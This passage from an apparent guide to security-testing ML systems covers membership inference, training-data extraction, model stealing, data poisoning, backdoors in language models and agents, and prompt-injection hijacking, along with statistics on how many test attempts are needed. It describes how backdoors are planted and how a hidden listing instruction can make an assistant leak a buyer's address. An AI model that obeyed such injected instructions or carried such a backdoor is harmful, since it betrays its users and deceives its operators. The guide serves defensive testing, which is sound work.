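estimates both probabilities from the reference models, and calls the record a member if Λ is high enough. All the training happens offline.

Anley reproduced an earlier version of this attack, in which a classifier learns from the shadow models' outputs to tell members from non-members. The target model predicted the length of hospital stays from invented patient records. The published results, added together, cover 8,000 members and 8,000 non-members. The attack correctly identified 81.6 per cent of the members and wrongly labelled 17.5 per cent of the non-members as members, for an average accuracy of 82 per cent.

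At those rates, most of the people the attack flags as members in a realistic population would be false positives. Suppose the attacker has the details of 10,000 patients, 100 of whom were in the training data. The attack would flag about 82 real members and 1,730 other people, so fewer than one in twenty flags would be correct. A different attack that flags only 10 per cent of members and 0.1 per cent of non-members has an average accuracy of just 55 per cent on a balanced test. In this population, however, it would flag ten real members and about ten other people, so about half of its flags would be correct.

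For this reason, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini et al., 2022) argues that researchers should report how many training records an attack identifies at a very low false-positive rate. Testers can measure this more easily than attackers can, because the client can tell them which records were in the training data.

### Making a language model repeat its training text

Verbatim extraction gives the attacker a real record rather than a composite or a guess, and it requires only text output from the model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while the output drifted into other text, some of which came from the training data. About $200 in queries yielded more than 10,000 distinct passages. A passage counted only if at least 50 consecutive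 tokens (words or parts of words) matched text in a large collection gathered mostly from the web.

In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover particular books. They gave a model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. They then measured the share of the book that the model reproduced in long, nearly verbatim blocks. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, this was 95.8 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent with Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent with GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 complied only after a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's refusals, and GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue.

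These models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently. A famous book also appears in training data many times, so it is probably much easier to extract than a customer's letter that appears once. An outside attacker would also have difficulty telling a memorized letter from an invented one. Testers can check by searching the training data, if the client lets them.

### Solving a linear model

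The cheapest model to copy is a logistic model, which multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds a constant b and converts the sum into a probability p. The conversion is reversible:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d.

If the interface returns exact probabilities, each query gives one linear equation, so d + 1 independent queries determine the d + 1 unknowns. With two inputs, the attacker could submit (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Answers of 0.50, 0.88 and 0.27 correspond to log-odds of about 0, 2 and −1. The constant is therefore 0 and the weights are 2 and −1, so three queries are enough to copy the model.

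Rounding makes the solution approximate. A probability reported as 0.83 could be anything from 0.825 to 0.835, which puts the left-hand side between 1.55 and 1.62. Extra queries can average out much of this error.

An attacker can also copy a model from its labels alone, but this takes more queries. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) used 900 label queries to copy a linear classifier with 64 inputs, with an error in the weights of at most 0.0001. With exact probabilities, 65 queries would have been enough. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query, the 900 queries cost nine cents. Labels reveal only the relative sizes of the weights, because doubling every weight leaves the labels unchanged, so the copy gives the right labels but not the right probabilities. They also tested a defence that returns the wrong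 label 40 per cent of the time. This raised the attack to 36,546 queries and its cost by $3.56 to $3.65, but would have ruined the service for honest customers.

The last layer of a large language model is linear, even though the model as a whole is not. It multiplies a list of k internal values by a table of weights, W, to produce a score for every possible next token. A model may have tens of thousands of possible tokens but only a few thousand internal values, so all its score lists are weighted sums of the same k columns of W. An attacker who collects more than k score lists can find k by counting how many are linearly independent, and can then work out W up to a change of coordinates.

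In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. The attack requires an interface that reveals enough about the model's token scores to reconstruct the full list of them, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. Because the attack recovers only one of many layers, it doesn't give the attacker a working copy of the model.

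### Training a copy of a deep network

To copy a whole deep network, attackers usually submit their own data, record the answers and train a new network on the pairs. Large campaigns to copy commercial chatbots use the same method. Pearce and Severi advise red teams to use this method "all the time". The attacker's data need not resemble the target's. Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, describe earlier attacks that used public photographs from outside the target's field and, for language models, random sequences of words. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) points out that an attacker may also train a surrogate on records reconstructed through inversion.

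A copy's *accuracy* is how often it gives the right answer, and its *fidelity* is how often it gives the same answer as the target, mistakes included. A competitor who wants a free product needs accuracy, but the marketplace's seller needs fidelity to find photographs that the real classifier misjudges.

No formula gives the number of queries in advance, and accuracy can rise slowly as queries are added. When Li and colleagues trained surrogates of one face-recognition model, 2,500 queries produced a copy that identified 22 or 37 per cent of private faces correctly, depending on the generator. With 10,000 queries, the figures were 25 and 45 per cent. The extra queries helped little because the target model kept assigning the generated faces to the same people. In one sample of 20,000 faces, it assigned none to 66 per cent of the people in its list. Better-chosen inputs would probably have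 helped more than additional queries.

Training a model to resist adversarial examples can make it easier to copy. Khaled and colleagues found that copies of adversarially trained models reached up to 1.2 times the accuracy and fidelity of copies of ordinary models, with less than three-quarters of the queries. Smith and colleagues found that models that better resist adversarial examples also leak more recognisable faces under inversion. If the marketplace retrains its classifier to resist altered photographs, it should also repeat the extraction test.

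### Setting the threshold before the first query

All these attacks can stop part-way and still leave the attacker with something, such as a blurred face, a copy that is right about most inputs, or three chapters of a book. The testers and the client should agree in advance on how much counts as harm, because the client can fairly object if the testers decide afterwards. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' definition of model extraction is a good template. It requires the copy's error to stay below a fixed limit, within a fixed number of queries, with a stated probability.

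For a copied model, the threshold might be agreement with the target on 95 per cent of inputs, but the choice of inputs matters as much as the percentage. If the marketplace allows 98 per cent of uploads, a program that always answers "allowed" will agree with the classifier 98 per cent of the time and still be worthless to the seller. The testers should measure agreement separately on blocked photographs and on altered ones near the decision boundary. Better still, they can check whether photographs prepared using the copy get past the real classifier. The surrogates of Li and colleagues would have fallen far short of a 95 per cent threshold, yet they greatly reduced the number of queries needed for inversion.

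Recovering one recognisable training record may be enough to count as a successful attack. Recognisability is hard to judge when the attack uses a generator, because the generator produces a convincing face whether or not the model has leaked anything. Testers can show each reconstruction to several judges beside photographs of five similar-looking people, one of whom is the target. If the model has leaked nothing, the judges should pick the target about one time in five. For membership inference, the threshold could be set on the share of members the attack identifies while wrongly naming no more than one non-member in 1,000.

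A fixed threshold also lets testers stop early. If a copy reaches the threshold after 3,000 of 10,000 queries, they can spend the remaining time elsewhere. Missing the threshold is less conclusive, because a better-tuned attack might have succeeded with the same budget. Testers also can't safely extrapolate beyond their last query. In the experiments by Kahla and colleagues, success rose with the query budget up to a point and then declined. If an attack misses the threshold, the report should therefore state the best result, the number of queries it took, and whether results were still improving when the testers stopped.

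## How long does data poisoning take, and how can it be tested?

Planted records do not affect a model until its next training run, which may be weeks away. But some systems look records up instead of learning from them, and in those systems a planted record can take effect at the next request.

Against a model that learns from contributed data, the attack has five steps:

1. The attacker finds a way to contribute. The marketplace's seller already has one, an ordinary account.
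2. The attacker plants the records. At 200 uploads a day, 250 photographs take one account two days.
3. The records go through filtering and labelling. This takes as long as the moderators' backlog, and some records will not survive it.
4. The developer trains a model on the data and releases it. The attacker can only wait.
5. The attacker triggers the planted behaviour or checks for it, which may take a single query.

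An attacker must put effort into finding access and planting records, then wait for the model to be trained and released. On the marketplace, the wait for training is between a day and a month, and the release can add to this. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) cites an industry report in which most companies took between 8 and 90 days to deploy a single model, and 18 per cent took longer. These figures are several years old and a routine monthly update should be quicker, but a tester still needs to ask how long a trained model waits before release.

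Anley notes that many companies train later versions of a model on data selected from the live system, and that training and live servers often share a cloud environment and can reach each other. An attacker who breaks into the live system by conventional means may therefore be able to write to the training data directly.

### Buying a way into a web dataset

Developers of large models collect much of their data from the public web, so an attacker has to control something they will download. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to ensure this.

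The first uses expired domain names. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so each developer has to download the pictures separately. When the domain behind an address expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02 per cent of the images in each of ten datasets, and 0.79 per cent in the most exposed one. The buyer doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every later download gets the new picture.

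Poisoning Wikipedia instead requires exact timing. Its editors revert vandalism within a few minutes on average, so an edit made at a random moment will rarely end up in a dataset. But the official snapshot process visits articles in a documented order, and an attacker can predict each visit to the minute. An edit made just before the visit stays in that snapshot even if a moderator removes it from the site moments later. The attacker's work takes a few minutes, but a model may not be trained on the snapshot until months later.

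Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted integrity checks, which compare each download with a fingerprint of the original. For snapshots, the researchers recommended visiting pages in random order or holding back new edits until moderators have time to revert malicious ones. The prices and vulnerabilities date from 2022 and 2023, so testers should look for current ones.

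### Retrieval stores and agent memory

Many chatbots search a store of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and add them to the prompt. A planted document can affect the answer as soon as the search index includes it, because the model doesn't have to be trained on it. If the marketplace ran an assistant that answered buyers' questions from the listings, a seller could put a false claim in a listing and the assistant could repeat it the same day.

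A poisoning attack may need only a few documents. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites an attack called PoisonedRAG that succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with five planted documents per target question. The attacker has to choose the questions in advance and plant documents for each one, so the number of documents grows with the number of questions.

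A tester can check a retrieval store within an ordinary engagement. OWASP advises sending a test document through the real intake, confirming that searches return it, and only then testing whether the model acts on it. Pasting the text straight into the prompt doesn't test the intake. OWASP also recommends planting text in documents that are unlikely to rank first, because re-sorting search results can bring up unexpected passages. Testers should record the delay between submission and first appearance, which may range from seconds to a night depending on the system, because it replaces the wait for training.

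Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, may also keep notes from one session to the next. OWASP lists persistent memory poisoning among the main threats to agents but gives no success rates. A tester can check for it by planting a harmless false note in one session, then opening a new session to see whether the agent relies on the note. The claim that poisoning is slow applies to training data, so a tester should find out which data stores a system reads from before accepting it.

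### Degraded models, targeted errors and backdoors

A poisoner may want to make a model worse at everything, change its answers on one chosen topic or task, or plant a *backdoor*. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as the patterned backdrop in the seller's photographs.

General degradation seems to depend on the share of the data that the attacker controls. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with different shares of corruption and compared each with a matching clean model. Their measure was perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. On clean text, the relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

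Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

where ε is the corrupted share and C and a are constants fitted to the results.

The fitted values of the exponent a were not whole numbers, and they changed with the model's size and the length of training. By a simple argument, a should be 2. A small share of poison moves the model's weights by an amount proportional to ε, and because the loss is flat around the best weights, it rises only in proportion to ε². If a is 2, halving the share cuts the damage to a quarter, but if a is 1.5, the damage falls only to 35 per cent. A tester who measures the damage at one share therefore can't safely calculate it for another.

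An attacker can cause targeted errors with very few poisoned records, though success varies widely. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, includes an experiment on a story-writing task that increased the number of poisoned examples from 10 to 20, or 2 per cent of the training set. The attack's success rate rose in seven of eight set-ups, in one of them from 4.8 to 28.6 per cent.

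### How many documents a backdoor takes

For years, researchers also expressed the dose of a backdoor attack as a percentage of the training data. This made attacks on large models look impractical, because a fixed percentage of a growing dataset soon becomes more text than an outsider could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the dose must grow with the dataset.

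They trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A poisoned document began as ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random words, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data. They repeated each combination with three *seeds*, the numbers that fix the random choices in training, such as the order of the data, for a total of 72 models.

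The team saw no successful attack with 100 documents, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every model size. The trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200, when a rise of 50 was enough to make the text noticeably broken. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, so a 20-fold dilution made little difference.

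Results were similar for *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), each poisoned example paired a triggered request with only the word "Sure". In training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, the share of triggered answers that began with "Sure" approached 100 per cent at between 20 and 50 poisoned examples.

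*TARE* (2026) reproduced the dose-response pattern on Pythia-410M, a small language model, with three seeds per dose. At 50 documents, the attack success rate was between 60 and 79 per cent by the most lenient of three thresholds. At 250 documents, all three seeds reached 100 per cent, and larger doses did not increase the rate further.

An attack can take much less time if it requires a fixed number of poisoned examples rather than a fixed share of the training data. If the marketplace trains on a million photographs, one account would need 50 days to upload one per cent of them, or 10,000 photographs, but only two days to upload 250. These experiments used language models, so the figure of 250 should not be applied to an image classifier without testing.

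### Where 250 documents were not enough

Anthropic claims the result only for "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues also left open whether such backdoors survive the realistic training that turns a raw language model into a product, and whether more complex behaviours need more data.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent. The backdoor was designed to make the agent produce a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server when a trigger appeared. One trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which might appear in a victim's own request.

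With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 per cent of the test requests, and in about half of single tries. When the trigger was a rare string of characters hidden in other text, the success rate over 32 tries was only 10.5 per cent. The attack needed far more than 250 documents. Success was 0.0 per cent in five runs with 250 documents, covering three model sizes and both triggers, and between 0.0 and 1.4 per cent in four runs with 2,500.

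Document length explains part of the gap. Based on the stated poisoning rates, Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, while Souly and colleagues' averaged 1,680. But 2,500 of the shorter documents contain slightly more text than 250 of the longer ones, and they had almost no effect. The more likely reason is the task, since producing random words after a trigger is easier to learn than producing one exact command in a new format after several rounds of clean training. The two studies are therefore consistent, but together they rule out 250 documents as a general threshold.

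It is also unclear how far the constant count extends. With 50,000 documents and the rare-string trigger, success was 0.6 per cent on the smallest model, 20.8 per cent on the middle one and 0.8 per cent on the largest, though the models' datasets differed in size. Each figure comes from a single run, and results vary widely with the random seed. At the 0.1 per cent dose, success ranged from 24 to 84 per cent across three runs of the middle model with the file-path trigger.

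The choice of poisoned examples can matter as much as their number. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed. Changing only which examples they used moved the attack's success rate between 3 and 80 per cent. Choosing nine examples from a pool of 900 gives about 10²¹ possible sets, too many to try them all. They therefore used a few hundred trial runs to train a second model to predict which sets would work, and beat the strongest existing selection methods by 30 percentage points on average. A test that uses one randomly chosen set can therefore badly understate what a careful attacker would achieve.

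Later clean training sometimes removes a backdoor, but not always. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2 per cent) gave the attack a success rate above 90 per cent. Clean training on people's preferences between answers then deactivated the backdoor. The same kind of training left Hu and colleagues' backdoor essentially unchanged.

### Training a replica

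Since no published threshold fits every system, testers have to measure the dose on a copy of the client's pipeline, with the same starting model, the same filters and all the later training stages. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the middle model responded to the file-path trigger in 2.9 per cent of cases after the first stage and in 55.9 per cent after the next. The first rate was low because the raw model had not yet learned the format of an agent's conversations, so a test that stopped at that stage would have missed most of the effect.

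For the marketplace, the testers could train classifiers with 0, 50, 200, 800 and 3,200 planted photographs. Each shows an innocent item in front of the patterned backdrop and carries the label "harmless". The testers keep a register of every planted file and store the poisoned models apart from the production system. Five doses with three seeds each make 15 runs. At six hours a run, they take

5 × 3 × 6 = 90 machine-hours,

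which is under four days on one machine and 30 hours on three. In production, the testers would wait up to a month for a single run at a single dose, and real buyers would be exposed to the result.

For each trained classifier, the testers submit prohibited photographs with and without the backdrop, and then a normal set of photographs to measure ordinary accuracy. They should also try similar backdrops, as Souly and colleagues did with near-copies of their trigger phrase, to see how closely a backdrop must match the original to trigger the backdoor. Ordinary accuracy alone does not reveal the poisoning. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean one 58.3.

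The three runs with no planted photographs are the clean controls, and their classifiers need to be tested on the same triggered photographs as the others. Suppose the clean classifiers allow 4 per cent of prohibited photographs without the backdrop and 9 per cent with it, while classifiers trained with 800 planted photographs allow 5 per cent without it and 62 per cent with it. The backdrop itself accounts for the clean classifiers' rise from 4 to 9 per cent, and the poisoning accounts for the difference between 9 and 62 per cent.

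Each run at a given dose should use a different selection of photographs as well as a different seed. This keeps the total at 15 runs, but the testers can't tell whether the selection or the seed caused any spread in the results. If the three results at 800 photographs are far apart, the testers can train models on three selections with three seeds each at that dose, which takes another 54 machine-hours.

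Testers can use less machine time by measuring several doses in one run. In *Poisoning the Genome* (2026), a study of models trained on DNA sequences, one schedule placed the poison so that the model had seen N f² poisoned records after a fraction f of training. With N = 3,200, the classifier would have seen 50 planted photographs after an eighth of the run, 200 after a quarter, 800 after half and 3,200 at the end. Three such runs and three clean ones take 36 machine-hours if the testers save a copy of the model at each point. However, dose and training time rise together, so a weak effect at 50 photographs may only mean that the classifier had barely begun to learn. An effect that appears halfway through may also fade, since Souly and colleagues found that continued clean training slowly weakened a backdoor. This design is therefore better for finding which range of doses to study than for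 the final measurement.

Some models are too expensive to train even once. Testers can instead resume training from a saved checkpoint, as Souly and colleagues did in part of their study with a 6.9-billion-parameter model saved halfway through training. If the replica uses only a tenth of the client's data, testers have to decide whether to reduce the number of poisoned examples too. They should keep the poisoned share of the data constant when testing for general degradation, but the evidence favours keeping the number of poisoned examples constant when testing for a backdoor. If they can afford it, they can run both versions to see how much the choice matters.

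### Tracing harmless records through the real intake

The replica shows what happens if 800 planted photographs reach the training set. Finding out whether they would reach it requires a separate test on the production system, using records that can do no damage if something goes wrong.

The testers upload perhaps 50 ordinary photographs of permitted goods through normal seller accounts. None contains the trigger, and each carries a different small mark because the classifier could learn a mark shared by all 50. The testers record the ID the marketplace assigns to each upload, since resizing or compression would change the file's fingerprint. They then follow the photographs through storage, duplicate removal, moderation and selection for training. If the selection job runs only once a month, the client can run it early as a trial without starting the training.

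Suppose 12 of the 50 photographs reach the selected set. A seller would then need to upload about four photographs for each one selected, and the doses in the replica would take the following amounts of time to deliver.

| Planted photographs in the training set | Uploads needed | Days for one account | Days for five accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 208 | 2 | 1 |
| 200 | 833 | 5 | 1 |
| 800 | 3,333 | 17 | 4 |
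| 3,200 | 13,333 | 67 | 14 |

If the backdoor first works at 800 photographs, one patient seller can plant enough between two training runs. If it needs 3,200, the seller must buy more accounts or, if the marketplace keeps old photographs in its training data, spread the uploads over several months. The survival rate is imprecise because it is based on only 50 marked photographs. It may also be too high, because a filter that lets varied, ordinary pictures through might catch hundreds with the same backdrop. The testers can check this by running the real planted photographs through the replica's copy of the filters.

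The photographs are easiest to remove before training begins. The rules of engagement should specify who removes them, and the testers supply the list of upload numbers. The client deletes the photographs from the main store and from every prepared training set, cache and backup that might feed a later run, then searches for the numbers again. Frozen snapshots need particular care because deleting the original leaves the copy in place, as with the reverted Wikipedia edits. Retrieval stores need the same check, and OWASP advises confirming that a deleted document is also gone from the search index and any cache.

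If a training run has already used the marked photographs, deleting the files won't change the model. Fifty correctly labelled pictures among a million should have no noticeable effect, so the client may keep using that model until the next monthly run replaces it. To remove their effect completely, the client has to restore a model saved before the test or retrain without the photographs.

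## How many attempts must a test make, and what does a clean result show?

A tester who has chosen an attack still has to decide how many times to try it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

To have a chance c of seeing at least one success, the tester needs

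k = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance of a success | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 |

If an attack works 1 per cent of the time, a tester who makes 20 attempts will see all of them fail about four times in five.

The formula suits language models best because their answers to the same prompt vary. Against the marketplace's classifier, each attempt has to use a new photograph or run a new search with different random changes.

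### Thirty challenges on a public site

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 days of attacks on Crucible, a site where anyone can try to make protected language models reveal a secret or break a rule. The security company Dreadnode runs the site and employs the researchers. 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. Only 1.97 per cent of the queries succeeded, but users eventually solved the challenge in 48.79 per cent of user-challenge pairs (one user working on one challenge).

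Users made about 32 attempts per pair on average. With p = 0.0197 and k = 32, the formula predicts that they would solve 47 per cent of pairs, which is very close to the real figure. The match is mostly luck, and a success rate averaged over different targets can be badly wrong for any one of them. On the hardest challenge, users made about 177 attempts each, so the site-wide rate would predict that 97 per cent of them solved it, but only 14 out of 311 (4.5 per cent) did. On the easiest, 28 per cent of submissions succeeded and 95 per cent of users found a solution.

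The attempts were not independent either. Users read each answer and adjusted the next attempt, which should raise the chance of success over time. They also gave up when they saw no way forward. The median user made 18 attempts in all, and the most active made 37,698. A quarter of all attempts went to the hardest challenge, so the 1.97 per cent figure largely reflects persistent users' attempts on difficult targets.

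Users who wrote scripts did better than those who typed. Users solved 69.5 per cent of the pairs in which they used any automation, compared with 47.6 per cent of those they worked on entirely by hand. Automation was rare, and users tried it in 347 of about 6,600 pairs. They solved 76.9 per cent of the 160 pairs they automated throughout and 63.1 per cent of the 187 in which they mixed both methods.

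These figures don't show how much a script would help a given tester. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so the comparison is largely between many attempts and few. The classification method adds to this, because the researchers first labelled every session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. They later used two language models to classify the less obvious sessions, and one labelled 580 sessions as automated while the other labelled 881. Users also chose their own method. People who can write an attack script are probably more skilled already, and a casual visitor who leaves after three tries counts as a manual failure.

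Automation makes it practical to keep trying long after a person would have stopped. One automated session succeeded on its 614th attempt, so a test with a limit of 500 attempts would have recorded no success.

The study's time comparisons are too inconsistent to help in planning a test. Mulla and colleagues give median solving times of 11.6 minutes with automation and 1.5 minutes by hand and call this a 5.2-fold difference, but the ratio is 7.7. For one challenge, they compare automated solutions with manual ones that took 167 minutes, but their table lists no manual solutions. For another, manual users are 6.7 times faster than automated ones in the text but several hundred times slower in the table. The table's heading gives the unit as hours, but some of the figures fit the text only if they are minutes.

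### Repeated attempts against agents

In *indirect prompt injection*, also called agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent carries them out. For example, if the marketplace lets its buyers' assistant send messages as well as read listings, a seller could hide instructions in a listing that make the assistant send the seller a buyer's address.

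The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested hijacking attacks on an agent powered by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, covers five tasks that an attacker might set the agent, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent with one attempt at each attack to 80 per cent with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded.

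Anthropic has since published similar figures for its own models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100 on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports success rates of 17.8 per cent with one attempt and 78.6 per cent with 200 when the model used a graphical interface without extra safeguards. With safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was still 57.1 per cent. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures for two later models on a newer benchmark. The last column of the table gives the formula's prediction from the one-attempt rate.

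| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five hijacking tasks | 57% | 80% in 25 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7.2% |
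| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3.0% |

The formula overestimates every time, most likely because some attacks nearly always work and others almost never do. Suppose ten attacks succeed 10 per cent of the time on average. If each attack has a 10 per cent chance per try, it has a 65 per cent chance of working at least once in ten tries. If one attack always works and the other nine never do, only 10 per cent of the attacks will ever work, however often the tester repeats them.

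In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) measured this spread by generating 384 attacks and running each one 50 times against an application built on GPT-4o. Many attacks almost never worked, while others worked much more often. A single try can easily misclassify an attack, since one that works 30 per cent of the time will usually fail on the first attempt. Testers should therefore repeat promising attacks as well as successful ones. Fifty repeats give an attack's success rate to within about 14 percentage points.

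A client who wants to know what an attacker could do with 100 attempts needs a test that makes 100 attempts, at least on a sample of goals, because the result can't be worked out from the one-attempt rate alone. Few developers publish the figures a client would need to compare models. Among the documents that VentureBeat compared in 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gave results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score against known attacks, and VentureBeat found no multi-attempt figures for Google's Gemini 3 models or Meta's Llama models.

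Even one developer's figures may not be comparable over time. According to TechFeed, Anthropic replaced its older benchmark because its models had nearly reached the limit of what the benchmark could measure. The new one has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The drop from 33.6 per cent in ten attempts for Opus 4.5 to 2.0 per cent in 15 attempts for Opus 5 therefore reflects both a better model and a different test.

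### Better attacks or more attempts

An attacker who studies the target can gain far more than one who repeats the same attacks. In a separate experiment, CAISI worked with testers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They developed the attacks on some tasks a user might give the agent and tested them on others. The success rate rose from 11 per cent for the strongest existing attack to 81 per cent for the strongest new one. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings that the testers had not designed them for.

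Automated attackers may now be better than people at finding prompt injections. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a model that finds them, by having it compete against defending models. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that it broke GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of a set of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in only a small share of the same set. A clean report from those testers on a scenario they failed to break would have been stronger evidence of their limits than of the model's security.

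GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, fails on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections. If every attempt had that chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 2,000 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The model's failure rate may be higher against other attackers, because OpenAI trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks. A client should ask for results from an attacker that the developer did not use in training.

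The networking company Cisco attacked 15 commercial models with 30,090 single prompts and with 1,456 conversations of about five prompts each, in which the attacker could respond to refusals. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the success rate against GPT-5.4 was 2.7 per cent with single prompts and 24.7 per cent in conversations. For Claude Opus 4.6 it rose from 3.6 to 16.2 per cent, and for Gemini 3 Pro from 18.1 to 73.3 per cent, but for Amazon's Nova Micro it fell from 64.9 to 30.9 per cent.

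Extra attempts can never lower the chance of at least one success, so the two tests must have differed in more than the number of prompts. A single-prompt test therefore cannot replace a conversational one, even for ranking models roughly. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest conversational rate, about 8 per cent, despite a relatively high single-prompt rate (Help Net Security, *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, 2026). Configuration also affected the results, as switching on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast cut its conversational rate from 88.3 to 43.5 per cent.

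With enough attempts, someone will usually find a way in. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and found at least one successful attack against every model. That finding alone is weak evidence of how secure each model was, because each faced about 19,000 attempts on average. If each attempt independently had a one in 6,400 chance of success, that many attempts would still have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

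The competition is more useful as a source of ready-made attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A tester with little time can therefore start with attacks that have already worked on a strong model.

### What zero successes rule out

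Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts and none succeeds. The 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is the value of p at which such a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 300 clean attempts, the upper bound is about 1 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that.

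A system with a true attack success rate of 0.1 per cent per attempt would pass this 300-attempt test about three times in four. An attacker with 1,000 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of breaking it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

Published clean results have the same limits. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. If these were 129 independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the attack success rate is about 2.3 per cent. That is a strong result for a browser agent, but the sample is too small to support the headline's suggestion that the problem may be solved.

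The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. The same model had the 78.6 per cent failure rate in the table above when it used a graphical interface. A tester who had looked only at coding could have reported that the model was secure.

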